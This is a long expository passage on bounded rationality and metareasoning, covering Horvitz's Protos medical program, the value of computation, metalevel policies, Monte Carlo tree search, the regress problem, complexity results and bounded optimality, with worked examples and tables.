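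The program calculates this probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables, which can take a long time. It therefore uses an anytime method, which gives upper and lower limits for the probability and gradually narrows the gap between them. Horvitz and colleagues found that, in a typical case on their computer, the gap halved about every 36 seconds. Protos uses this performance profile to estimate how much further calculation would improve the decision, subtracts the loss caused by the delay, and stops when the result is no longer positive.

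*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes a breathing case in which Protos recommended treatment after 20 seconds, before the limits had shown which decision was right. In a less urgent version of the case, it continued for 42 seconds, by which time the limits had shown the right decision.

Horvitz also tested Protos on a patient with very low blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause was either heart failure or low blood volume. The treatments conflict because one removes fluid from the body and the other adds it. On a scale from 0 to 1, he valued prompt, correct treatment at 1.00 for low blood volume and 0.20 for heart failure. He valued mistakenly treating for heart failure at 0.40 and mistakenly treating for low blood volume at 0.05. With these values, a doctor who acts immediately should treat for heart failure only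 if its probability is above 0.8. The full calculation had 108 parts and took 865 seconds.

| Case | When Protos stopped | Value of its recommendation | Value after the full calculation | Value if the full calculation took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 seconds | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Second, with different test results | 89 seconds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Second, with delay more harmful in heart failure | 113 seconds | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

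In the first case, Protos had completed only one of the 108 parts, but that was enough to find the right treatment. In the second case, it recommended treating for low blood volume, although an instant exact calculation would have favoured treating for heart failure. According to Horvitz's figures, acting on this recommendation was still worth more than waiting 13 minutes for the full calculation.

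The second case also shows a weakness of looking only a short way ahead. Further calculation became worthwhile again at about 120 seconds, but Protos had already stopped. In the third row, Horvitz doubled the rate at which delay reduces the benefit of treating heart failure. Protos then took longer and recommended the other treatment, because delay affects both the harm from waiting and the probability at which each treatment is worthwhile. So both the stopping time and the treatment can depend on an estimate of how harmful delay is, and doctors may not know that precisely.

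Horvitz exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay because his networks were too small to test the method under realistic conditions. A doctor usually has more time than these cases allow. The values in the table come from the same model that Protos used to make its decisions, so they don't show that patients would have done better.

Protos's model includes how quickly each treatment loses value during deliberation, but Horvitz assumed that no new information would arrive while the program was calculating. In a real intensive care unit, a new blood pressure reading might arrive after 30 seconds and change the probability being calculated. The program would then have to decide whether to finish the old calculation, start again with the new reading, or act on the limits it already had.

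## How can an agent decide what to think about next?

Protos had only one calculation to run, so it only had to decide when to stop. Most agents also have to choose among several lines of thought. The courier could shorten her best route a little more, sketch a different one, or check a driving time that looks wrong. One way to choose is to treat each computation as an action that takes time and has an uncertain benefit, and to estimate how much it would improve the final decision.

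### The value of a computation

This approach grew out of work on the value of information. In 1966 Ronald Howard calculated how much a decision-maker should pay to learn a fact before choosing. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), in 1968 James Matheson applied the same reasoning to computation, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to direct search in chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of rational metareasoning, set out in their 1991 book.

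Suppose option A is worth 0.5, and option B is worth either 0.2 or 0.7 with equal chance. B is worth 0.45 on average, so an agent that acts at once takes A and gets 0.5. If the agent first works out what B is worth, it will take B half the time and get 0.7, and otherwise take A and get 0.5. That averages 0.6, which is 0.10 more than acting at once. If the computation uses time and effort worth 0.03, the net gain is 0.07. If it uses more than 0.10 worth, the agent should act without it.

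If the agent will act straight after computation $k$, the value of that computation is

$$\text{VOC}(k) = E\big[\max_i \mu_i'\big] - \max_i \mu_i - \text{cost}(k)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the agent's present estimate of what option $i$ is worth and $\mu_i'$ is its estimate after the computation. If the agent may go on thinking, the full value also includes what it can gain from later computations, minus their costs.

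A computation that can't change the agent's choice is of no use. If B were worth either 0.1 or 0.49, for example, the agent would choose A in both cases. Russell and Wefald's search program DTA* applies this principle, as described in Prasangsit's (1999) summary of their book. More thought about the move that currently looks best is useful only if it could make that move look worse than the second-best one. That would require all the move's good continuations to turn out badly. DTA* therefore starts with the continuation least likely to turn out badly, because if that one still looks good after examination, examining the others can't change the choice. The program stops when no further step is worth the time it would take.

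A computation can also reveal a lot but be worth little. Suppose the courier is unsure about two things on her round. A customer is equally likely to be at the front desk or the loading bay, and a wrong guess wastes a minute. There is also a 10% chance that a bridge is closed, which will delay her by 30 minutes unless she knows in advance. Asking about the customer resolves more uncertainty (1 bit, compared with 0.47) but saves only half a minute on average, while asking about the bridge saves three minutes. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that an agent that always seeks the most information can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the value that a different computation would have given it. But when losses are bounded, information does set an upper limit on value, so a computation that reveals almost nothing about what matters is worth almost nothing.

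The agent has to calculate these values from its own beliefs, including those about its evaluator. Suppose the courier's best route takes 150 minutes and includes the drive that her map lists as one minute. Her next best route takes 160. If she is certain that the map is right, checking the drive is worth nothing, because it can't change her choice. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the drive really takes 30 minutes, checking would save her 19 minutes one time in 20, or nearly a minute on average, so a 30-second phone call is worth making. The theory can therefore lead an agent to look for its evaluator's mistakes, but only if the agent already suspects some.

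### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues formalised the choice of what to think about as a decision problem. A state is the list of results from the agent's computations so far, which determines what the agent believes about each option. In every state, the agent can run one of the available computations or stop thinking and act. Each computation subtracts $c$ from the agent's reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that follow from the agent's current beliefs. When the agent stops, it takes the option that looks best and receives that option's expected value.

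A metalevel policy says, for every state, which computation to run next or whether to stop. The best policy $\pi$ is the one that maximises

$$V^{\pi} = E^{\pi}\big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of computations the agent runs before stopping and $S_N$ is the state in which it stops. Both are uncertain at the start, since the agent may think longer after some results than after others.

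Thinking can't improve a choice by more than perfect information would. If the best policy spent more than this on average, the agent would do better by acting at once. Hay and colleagues used this to limit the average amount of thinking under the best policy:

$$E[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\Big(E\big[\max_i U_i\big] - \max_i \mu_i\Big)$$

Here $U_i$ is the true value of option $i$, and the bracketed expression is the value of perfect information. In the first example, perfect information is worth 0.10. If the agent could learn about B only through noisy simulations that each reduce its utility by 0.01, the best policy would run at most ten of them on average.

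In a particular case, however, the agent may rightly run many more simulations. In another example from Hay and colleagues, option A succeeds half the time, and option B's success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Each simulation of B shows one success or failure. If each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.006, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but about one time in 3,300 the agent still hasn't met this condition after 20.

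By then it has spent 0.12 on a decision for which perfect information was worth only 0.083. It should still continue, because it can't recover what it has spent, and evenly balanced results leave it in the same position as at the start. An agent can therefore be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth.

### Looking one step ahead

Finding the best metalevel policy usually takes far too much computation, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. The simplest is the myopic rule, under which an agent runs a computation only if it would be worthwhile as the last one before acting. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this rule calls for another computation, the best policy does too, because running that computation and then stopping would already be better than stopping now. An agent that follows the myopic rule therefore never deliberates for too long, but it may stop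 too early.

Looking one step ahead was enough in the earlier searches with known odds, but computations can be worthless singly and valuable together. Suppose A is worth 0.7 and B has an unknown success rate, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures in simulation, the agent's estimate of B is

$$\mu_B = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The estimate starts at 0.5. One success raises it to 0.67, which is still below 0.7, so a single simulation can't change the choice. The myopic rule therefore takes A immediately, even if simulations take almost no computation.

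Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 0.75. This happens one time in three and gains 0.05, so the average gain is about 0.0167. The agent needs the second simulation only if the first one succeeds, so it runs 1.5 simulations on average. Simulating is therefore worthwhile if the penalty per simulation is less than about 0.011. If the agent can also run a third simulation after two successes, this limit rises to about 0.0136.

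The myopic rule still helps show when to stop thinking. If it would stop in the present state and in every state that could follow, the best policy also stops. Hay and colleagues used this result to show that with one known option worth $\lambda$ and one option like B, the best policy never runs more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations. With A worth $\lambda = 0.7$ and a cost of $c = 0.01$ per simulation, the limit is 18. A computer can then find the best policy by working backwards from the last possible simulation, as the house seller did from her last day.

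### Why a fixed score for each option fails

Weitzman's rule scores each of Pandora's boxes separately, but Pandora must open a box before she can take its prize. An agent that can take an option without examining it may have no such scores to use, even if the options are independent.

Hay and colleagues show this with three options. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance, and the value of option 3 is known. Examining either of the first two reveals its value exactly but subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. The table gives the agent's expected gain, after these deductions, if it examines one option first and then proceeds as well as possible.

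| | Option 3 is worth 0 | Option 3 is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine option 1 first | 0.05 | 0.1375 |
| Examine option 2 first | 0.0125 | 0.20 |

When option 3 is worth 0, learning that option 2 is worth only 0.25 is of little use, because option 2 would still be ahead of the others, so the agent should examine option 1 first. When option 3 is worth 1, the agent has a good alternative if option 2 disappoints, so it should examine option 2 first. Changing the value of option 3, which needs no examination, therefore reverses the order in which the agent should examine the other two. This could not happen if each option had its own fixed score.

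### Simulations are not gambles

In Monte Carlo tree search, a program simulates many possible continuations of a game or plan to estimate the value of each move. The best-known version, UCT, dates from 2006 and is a relative of AlphaZero's search. At each position $s$, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + b\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$\hat{Q}$ is a move's average result and $N$ is the number of simulations, as in AlphaZero's formula. The constant $b$ sets the weight of the second term, which favours rarely tried moves and does not use learned proposals.

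This formula comes from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler keeps choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Every pull of a bad machine loses money, so the gambler should avoid machines that seem bad. But Sezener and Dayan (2020) point out in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* that an agent suffers no real regret during simulation. Only its final choice matters, so choosing what to simulate is what statisticians call a selection problem.

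Bandit rules give too few simulations to options that currently look worse. If simulations of two options are equally noisy, the agent estimates the difference between them most precisely by simulating each equally often. A bandit rule instead gives a growing share of simulations to whichever option is ahead. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, because they are designed for a gambler who plays forever.

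Tuisov shows which approximations turn the value of computation into UCT. At each position it passes through, the program looks for the best move there, instead of estimating how a simulation might change the move it will actually play. It also uses an optimistic estimate of each move's value in place of the expected improvement in its choice. As a result, it ignores how much the leading moves differ in value and how likely a discovery deep in the tree is to affect the final decision.

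Tuisov derives a version of A* in a similar way. Suppose the agent already has a complete path and acts as if extending a partial path would reveal the best way to finish that path. If the errors in its estimates follow the same distribution for every path, it should extend the path with the lowest value of $g + wh$, where $g$ is the cost of the path so far, $h$ is the estimated cost of the rest, and $w$ corrects for estimates that are systematically too low or too high. With $w = 1$, this is the order in which A* extends paths. The derivation shows why this order is sensible when time is short, but extending a path by one step rarely reveals the best way to finish it.

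### The blinkered rule

Hay and colleagues proposed a less short-sighted shortcut called the blinkered policy. For each option, it considers any number of further computations about that option, assuming the agent won't think about the others. It then runs the most valuable computation, or stops if none is worthwhile. In the example with A at 0.7, it finds the two-simulation plan that the myopic rule misses. The calculation stays manageable because it compares each option only with the best current estimate among the rest.

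The blinkered rule can still undervalue a computation that is useful only in combination with thinking about another option. In the three-option example with option 3 worth 0, examining option 2 alone can't change the choice. It has value only because the agent might examine option 1 afterwards, and the blinkered rule leaves out that possibility.

Hay and colleagues tested the blinkered rule against others on simulated choices among 25 options with unknown success rates. They measured how far each rule's choice fell short of the best option and added a penalty for each simulation it ran. Over a wide range of penalties, the blinkered rule did significantly better than all the others. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached states in which no single result could change its choice. UCB1, the bandit rule behind UCT, chose its simulations poorly even when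 the researchers combined it with a good stopping rule.

The options' success rates came from the same distribution that the blinkered rule assumed, and the simulations were noisy but right on average. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the rule would work for an agent with a biased simulator. More simulations would only make such an agent more confident in the wrong answer.

### An experiment with Go

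A Go program doesn't know in advance how good its moves are likely to be, so it can't calculate the value of a simulation exactly. Hay and colleagues derived an upper limit instead. Let $\bar{X}_\alpha$ be the average result of the leading move, and let $\bar{X}_i$ be the average of another move after $n_i$ simulations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value of $N$ further simulations of that other move is at most

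$$\frac{2N\,(1-\bar{X}_\alpha)}{n_i}\,\exp\!\big(-1.37\,(\bar{X}_\alpha-\bar{X}_i)^2\, n_i\big)$$

The limit falls quickly as a move's average drops further below the leader's. If the leader averages 0.60 and two other moves have had 100 simulations each, the limit is about 170 times as high for a move averaging 0.55 as for one averaging 0.40. A similar formula covers the leader, since further simulations might show that it is worse than the runner-up. When the researchers gave all rules a fixed number of simulations, between 200 and 2,000, in the 25-option problem, rules based on such limits did considerably better than UCB1.

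The researchers then modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose simulations this way at the current position while still using UCT deeper in the tree. The modified program stopped searching when no simulation had an estimated value above a set threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9-by-9 board, it won up to 64% of its games against the standard UCT version when each had 10,000 simulations per move.

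The advantage was largest for medium budgets. With few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with many, the saved simulations added little later. The improvement came from both a better choice of simulations and a better division of time between moves, so the 64% doesn't measure the effect of either alone. The researchers had chosen the threshold in trial games against the same opponent, and they left out Pachi's more advanced features to keep the comparison clear.

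### Allowing for later thought

The value of an option can depend on how much thinking the agent will do after choosing it. Sezener and Dayan illustrate this with two rooms, one with two closed boxes and the other with five. Each box contains an unknown amount of money, and you may keep the contents of one box in the room you enter. The rooms are equally good if you have to pick a box blindly, but the room with five is better if you can look inside the boxes first. If each amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best of two boxes averages 67 and the best of five averages 83.

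Sezener and Dayan define an action's static value as its worth if the agent does no further thinking, and its dynamic value as its worth if the agent could later resolve all its uncertainty. If the agent can do only a limited amount of later thinking, the action's true value lies between the two. Sezener and Dayan built one search method that picks the simulation with the greatest effect on static values and another that does the same for dynamic values.

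Sezener and Dayan tested both methods on peg solitaire, using a small board with nine pegs. The static method left the fewest pegs when the program could run only a few simulations. With many simulations, the dynamic method did as well as the best rival and better than the rest. This fits the assumption behind the dynamic value, that plenty of thinking is still to come. They recommend the two methods only when simulations themselves take a lot of computation, because both methods need a lot of calculation to choose each simulation.

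### Learning what to think about

An agent can also learn a metalevel policy from experience. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, started from the observation that the gain from a computation, if the agent continues well afterwards, lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. It is at least the gain from acting straight after that computation, and at most the gain from perfect information. Their method therefore estimates the value of computation as a weighted mixture:

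$$\widehat{\text{VOC}} = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\text{VPI} + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}} - w_4\,\text{cost}$$

$\text{VOI}_1$ is the gain from one computation, $\text{VPI}$ is the gain from knowing everything, and $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the gain from knowing everything relevant to that computation, such as the success rate of the option it simulates. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, to allow for the cost of further computations. The system tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps those that yield the highest reward after costs.

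The researchers compared this method with others on choices among two to five options, with at most 24 simulations per choice. The table gives the average result after subtracting a penalty for the simulations used.

| Method | Average result |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 |
| Blinkered rule | 0.656 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 |
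| Always thinking as long as possible | 0.20 |

The general-purpose deep learning method did worse than the myopic rule, even with more than 200,000 practice problems. The method with learned weights usually found a good policy after fewer than 10,000. It had much less to learn because its designers had already worked out which quantities matter.

The blinkered rule was slightly better here, but it assumes that each computation concerns only one option. In planning, a single step can belong to many plans. Callaway and colleagues therefore tested the methods on trees of plans two to six steps long, where the agent could uncover the reward at any point by giving up some of its total. The learned weights averaged a reward of 0.392 per step, against 0.368 for an adapted blinkered rule and 0.307 for the myopic rule. On trees small enough for the researchers to calculate the best policy, the learned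 policy received 98.4% as much reward.

Choosing computations also takes time, which these comparisons left out. Callaway and colleagues included it in a further test, in which an emergency manager facing a tornado has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The manager has one computer for running slow weather simulations. The loss is 1 for each city evacuated and 20 for each seriously damaged city that was not evacuated. Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage, so the expected loss from not evacuating it is 2, and the default is to evacuate.

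The myopic rule has trouble with this problem. In the researchers' model, one reassuring simulation lowers the risk for a city to 5%, where staying and evacuating are equally good, so running only one simulation gains nothing. Two reassuring simulations lower the risk to 3.3%, which makes staying better.

The learned policy chose each simulation in a few milliseconds, while running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when the researchers allowed several seconds per choice, the time spent choosing displaced at most one simulation. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, especially with 30 cities, but an even division is a weak baseline and the scenario is hypothetical. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its own computations work. Other researchers have since applied the value of computation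 to language models, as in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024).

### When the world moves during thought

A fixed penalty for each computation poorly describes thinking in a changing world. For example, a drone has to hover while it plans to avoid falling, and hovering drains its battery. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues studied agents that alternate between planning and acting. In their model, a state combines the situation in the world with the progress of the agent's planning program. At each step, the agent either takes the action its current plan recommends or does nothing while it plans for longer. The world may change in either case.

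Lin and colleagues proved that finding the best way to divide time between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, which means the extra work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But it is still harder than planning, so the agent would do better to spend that time on the original problem. The agent would also have to decide how long to spend working out the best division, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

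The researchers therefore used a myopic rule. Their planning program keeps an upper limit on the cost of each action and lowers it as planning continues. The agent assumes that the next round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did, and uses this assumption to estimate whether another round would improve its next action. The rule needs no training or prior information about the problem.

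They tested the rule on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where strong winds push the agent around on its way to a goal. The table compares the cost of following the agent's crude initial plan with the cost of the best plan if thinking added no cost.

| World | Initial plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Random winds, with various costs of thinking | 1,089 | 104 |
| Random winds, with various costs of acting | 767 | 68 |
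| Thinking and acting very expensive at the start | 979 | 114 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251 | 66 |
| The same, with an extra helpful wind | 119 | 66 |

In worlds with random winds, the rule did better than simple strategies such as planning for a fixed time and then acting, even when the researchers picked the best fixed time afterwards. It also did well where thinking carried a high penalty only at the starting point, because the agent moved away quickly and planned where the penalty was lower.

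The myopic rule gained little in the fourth world, where the wind blew the agent away from the goal while it was thinking. Planning briefly at the start and then acting was close to the best strategy there. An agent using the rule sometimes drifted into a cell it had never visited. Because it had no record of how planning had progressed from that cell, it had to think again, and it drifted further while it did so. In the last world, an extra wind gave the agent more chances to recover, and the rule performed much better.

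Lin and colleagues found that looking further ahead made performance worse, because each prediction about the planner's progress relied on the one before and the errors accumulated. A less myopic rule is better in theory, but its advantage in practice depends on how well the agent can predict its own thinking.

Later researchers have relaxed other assumptions. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) extends the theory to agents that don't fully know how their environment works, and so must learn about it while deciding how much to think. *When to Plan* (2026) trains an agent to choose between a fast reactive controller and a slower planner. Earlier systems that learned to switch between controllers assumed that reacting and planning take equally long, but this one learns to account for the difference. With enough practice, such an agent doesn't have to predict its planner's progress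 step by step, but what it has learned may not hold where delay is more dangerous than it was in training.

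## Is this just expected-utility maximisation with the cost of thinking added?

The best metalevel policy is the one with the highest expected utility, so bounded search may be nothing more than the classical theory applied to a larger problem. The rule for choosing a plan turns into a rule for choosing how to think:

$$\rho^{*} = \arg\max_{\rho \in R} \; \sum_{o \in O} P(o \mid \rho)\, U(o)$$

Here $\rho$ is a metalevel policy, $R$ is the set of all such policies, and each outcome $o$ includes the time the agent has spent thinking. I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality, according to *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021).

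Much behaviour that doesn't look like maximising fits this rule. The satisficer who accepted any option worth at least 0.8 was following the optimal policy for her search costs. Rosie the repair robot is also maximising when she fits the slightly worse picture tube, as long as her habit of not stopping to compare tubes works better on average than comparing them.

But the new rule is harder to follow than the old one, because an agent that can't compare all its plans is even less able to compare all its ways of thinking, or metalevel policies. Suppose the courier can run three different computations, each with two possible results, and has time for at most five steps of thought. After each result, she can run any of the three or stop and act. That gives her about 7 × 10¹⁶ metalevel policies, and seven steps would give her nearly 10⁶⁹.

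### Deciding how to decide

Choosing a plan takes thought, so does choosing a way of thinking, and so does deciding how long to spend on that choice. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) calls this the regress problem, in which including an agent's limits in a theory of rational choice leads to an endless series of higher-order decisions.

The series can take a finite amount of time. Suppose the courier plans for ten minutes, spends one minute choosing a planning method and six seconds choosing how to choose it, and so on, with each level taking a tenth as long as the one below. All the levels together take just over 11 minutes. But the levels may not get shorter, because choosing the best method can take more work than using a mediocre one.

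Even if the regress took no time, it would still leave a problem of justification. Every real agent stops at some level and follows a rule that it hasn't compared with the alternatives. If that rule is bad, the choices made under it may be bad too, even if the agent maximises in each one. Since Simon, many theorists have accepted that an agent can be rational without optimising. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin also asks whether optimising is enough to make an agent rational, and examines the regress among other topics.

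### Lipman's answer

Lipman (1991) argued in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* that the regress doesn't make the idea of an optimal way of thinking inconsistent. Suppose an agent can choose between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime and $0 if it is. The agent can see the number but, as in Savage's bet on a digit of π, hasn't worked out the answer. Lipman treats this as ordinary uncertainty. The agent considers both answers possible, although one is logically impossible, and it can rule out the impossible one by computation.

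Once the payment is uncertain, the agent has more than two options, because it can also try to test the number on a calculator. It may not know whether the calculator can handle 500 digits, so it could first buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. Each new set of options brings new uncertainty, which brings further options for resolving it. Let $S(O)$ be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options $O$, and let $D(S)$ be the options it has when it can also investigate the uncertainty $S$. Lipman asks whether there is a set for which

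$$O = D(S(O))$$

At such a fixed point, another level would add nothing, because the set already includes every way the agent could improve its view of its options.

The levels 1, 2, 3 and so on don't generally reach a fixed point. For example, one possible procedure starts with a computation about the original choice, then does one about the choice of method, and keeps moving up a level without end. It belongs to no finite level, because each finite level contains only questions about the levels below. Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels, using transfinite numbers, and proves that the extended sequence always reaches a fixed point.

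The proof requires a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty an agent can investigate in one computation. Without one, there would be a different computation for every subset of the possible states. A set always has more subsets than members, so no set of states could capture the agent's uncertainty about all those computations. The finite levels are enough if each computation draws on a bounded, finite number of levels and has finitely many possible results, and if there is a maximum number of steps.

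Lipman assumes that, at the fixed point, the agent takes the option it believes is best, since he sees no other way to explain its choice. Only the theorist has to go through the levels. But the proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and it takes the agent's beliefs as given, however mistaken. If the courier believes that checking the one-minute drive would be a waste of time, her decision not to check counts as optimal. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure. His result shows that a theorist can consistently describe a limited agent as maximising, but it doesn't show that the agent thinks well.

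### How hard it is to choose well

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may be unable to work out the best way to think. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three simple versions of this problem are at least NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

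In their first example, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and must plan delivery routes for its fleets in three cities by 5 am. It has a default plan for each fleet and can save money by improving it. If the company knows each fleet's performance profile, it can predict exactly how much any amount of planning time will save. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city. The company therefore can't rely on a good schedule for five hours of planning when deciding how to use six.

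The difficulty comes from planning methods that need a long start-up period before they save anything. Conitzer and Sandholm prove the result by translating the knapsack problem, of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size, into this one. An item's size becomes a method's start-up time, and its value becomes the savings that follow. The problem becomes easy if returns diminish steadily from the start. The company can then give each minute to the fleet where it saves the most, because no fleet will offer a larger gain later than it does now. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that returns often don't diminish throughout. Route-planning software may stop making progress by exchanging two links at a time, then start improving again when it exchanges three.

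This form of hardness is fairly mild. If the company plans in whole minutes, it can use dynamic programming to find the best division of time, adding one fleet at a time. For 100 fleets and five hours, that takes about 4.5 million comparisons, or a few seconds at a million comparisons per second.

In the second example, the results of thinking are uncertain. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig. The first site has a 1 in 8 chance of holding gold, worth 5. The second has an even chance of holding silver, worth 3, and the third has an even chance of holding copper, worth 2. Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units and the copper test two, and both are always right. The gold test takes two units and is right 14 times out of 15.

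| First test | What the robot does next | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Digs for silver | 1.50 |
| Gold | Tests for silver | 2.23 |
| Copper | Tests for silver | 2.25 |
| Silver | Tests for gold if there is silver, otherwise for copper | 2.28 |

If the robot finds silver, learning about copper can't change its choice, but a positive gold test can, because it raises the expected value of digging for gold to 3.33. Deciding which test to run first is NP-hard even when each option has at most one test with two possible results. The time limit makes this problem much harder than Pandora's, where she paid for each box and could score each one separately. In this example, though, the robot gains at least 0.73 by testing sensibly and only 0.05 more by choosing the best first test instead of the worst.

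In the third and hardest example, a robot finds a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it must walk away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, drop something and listen, or see whether it can walk around the gap.

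| Test | A yes leaves | A no leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Is it indoors? | staircase | all three |
| Does it hear the object land? | staircase or hole | hole or canyon |
| Can it walk around the gap? | staircase or hole | all three |

When the true state fits both answers, each answer is equally likely. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, which is worth 1/3 on average. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something, although that test alone can never make it certain. If it hears the object land, it should then check whether it is indoors. If not, it should check whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12 on average, while starting with either of the other tests is worth at most 1/3. In general, this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of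 memory. Planning the tests is like playing a game against nature, because each choice of test must allow for every possible result.

These results are about finding the exact best policy in the worst case. Conitzer and Sandholm say the results are not an argument against metareasoning, and suggest looking for approximate methods and easy special cases. They also suggest developing ways to control the metareasoning itself, which raises the regress again.

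### Limiting the thought about thought

An agent can escape the regress by reserving a share of its time for choosing a method and not asking whether that share is ideal. Horvitz studied how large it should be, and called this the metareasoning-partition problem. Suppose an agent has $T$ minutes and spends $m$ of them comparing methods. Assume that it then plans at a fraction $m/(m+1)$ of the best possible speed, so its useful planning amounts to

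$$(T - m)\,\frac{m}{m+1}$$

This is largest when $m = \sqrt{T+1} - 1$. With 8 minutes, the agent should spend 2 comparing methods, a quarter of its time. With 99 minutes, it should spend 9, about a tenth. If it spent a quarter of the 99 minutes instead, it would do 71 minutes' worth of planning rather than 81. In this model, always spending a quarter is never far from the best over that range, and the agent can do it without further thought.

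An agent can also learn a rule in advance. In experiments by Callaway and colleagues, the learned policy chose each simulation in milliseconds because most of the computation had happened during training. If learning a rule takes 100 hours and each use saves a minute, the agent recovers the training time after 6,000 uses. It may still have used a poor method to learn the rule, but the regress no longer delays each decision.

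### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Devika Subramanian developed bounded optimality, a standard that applies to an agent's program instead of its individual choices. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they argue that computer scientists can construct programs that are provably the best a given machine can run, and that AI research could aim to do this.

Hüllermeier and colleagues set out the definition beside that of perfect rationality. An agent function $f$ says what the agent does after any series of observations. Let $V(f, E, U)$ be its expected performance in the environment $E$, measured by $U$. A perfectly rational agent follows the best of all such functions:

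$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, E, U)$$

A real machine $M$ can't produce most of these functions, because its programs take time to run and must fit in its memory. If $\mathcal{P}_M$ is the set of programs that it can run, and $f(P, M)$ is the behaviour that results from running program $P$ on it, then the bounded-optimal program is

$$P_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_M} V\big(f(P, M), E, U\big)$$

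Russell distinguishes four types of rationality:

| Type | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Perfect | The agent always takes the best action, with no delay |
| Calculative | The agent's program would eventually work out the best action, however long that took |
| Metalevel | The agent controls its thinking as well as possible, given the methods it has for thinking |
| Bounded optimality | No other program would do better on the agent's machine |

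A program that listed every order of the courier's 20 stops would have calculative rationality, even though it would take 77,000 years to finish. Metalevel rationality comes closer to what she needs, but it takes her planning methods as given, and theorists who use it often leave out the time spent on metareasoning. Bounded optimality counts the time taken by everything the machine does. Suppose half of her rounds are easy and half are hard, and she can install one of four programs. The table gives the total minutes she spends planning and driving.

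| Program | Easy round | Hard round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses a quick rule | 160 | 180 | 170 |
| Always searches for 10 minutes | 165 | 160 | 162.5 |
| Studies the round for 3 minutes, then uses the better method | 163 | 163 | 163 |
| Guesses from the number of stops which method is better | 160.5 | 162 | 161.25 |

The program that studies each round always picks the right method but does worse than the program that always searches. The last program picks the wrong method one time in ten, but it is the best of the four because its guess takes almost no time. The bounded-optimal program for a machine may therefore contain little or no metareasoning.

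Someone still has to find that program. A machine with one kilobyte of program memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible programs, too many to try. A designer can search in advance, or a learning process or evolution can approximate the search. This moves the regress from the agent to its designer, who usually has more time and can spread the effort over many uses. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* identifies a class of designs for which the best configuration can be found efficiently, and discusses how an agent might learn such a configuration from experience.

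It also defines a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program $P$ meets this standard if there is some constant $k$ such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

$$V\big(f(P, kM), E, U\big) \;\ge\; V\big(f(P', M), E, U\big) \quad \text{for every } P' \in \mathcal{P}_M$$

where $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$. The program may waste computing power, but only by a constant factor. This is easier to prove, though it guarantees little in practice if $k$ turns out to be a million.

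The designer can be wrong about the environment or how to measure performance. If she tests thousands of programs on the courier's faulty map, the program with the highest score will probably be one that is especially good at finding the one-minute drive. Choosing the best program instead of the best plan still selects for errors, because the designer also relies on an evaluator.

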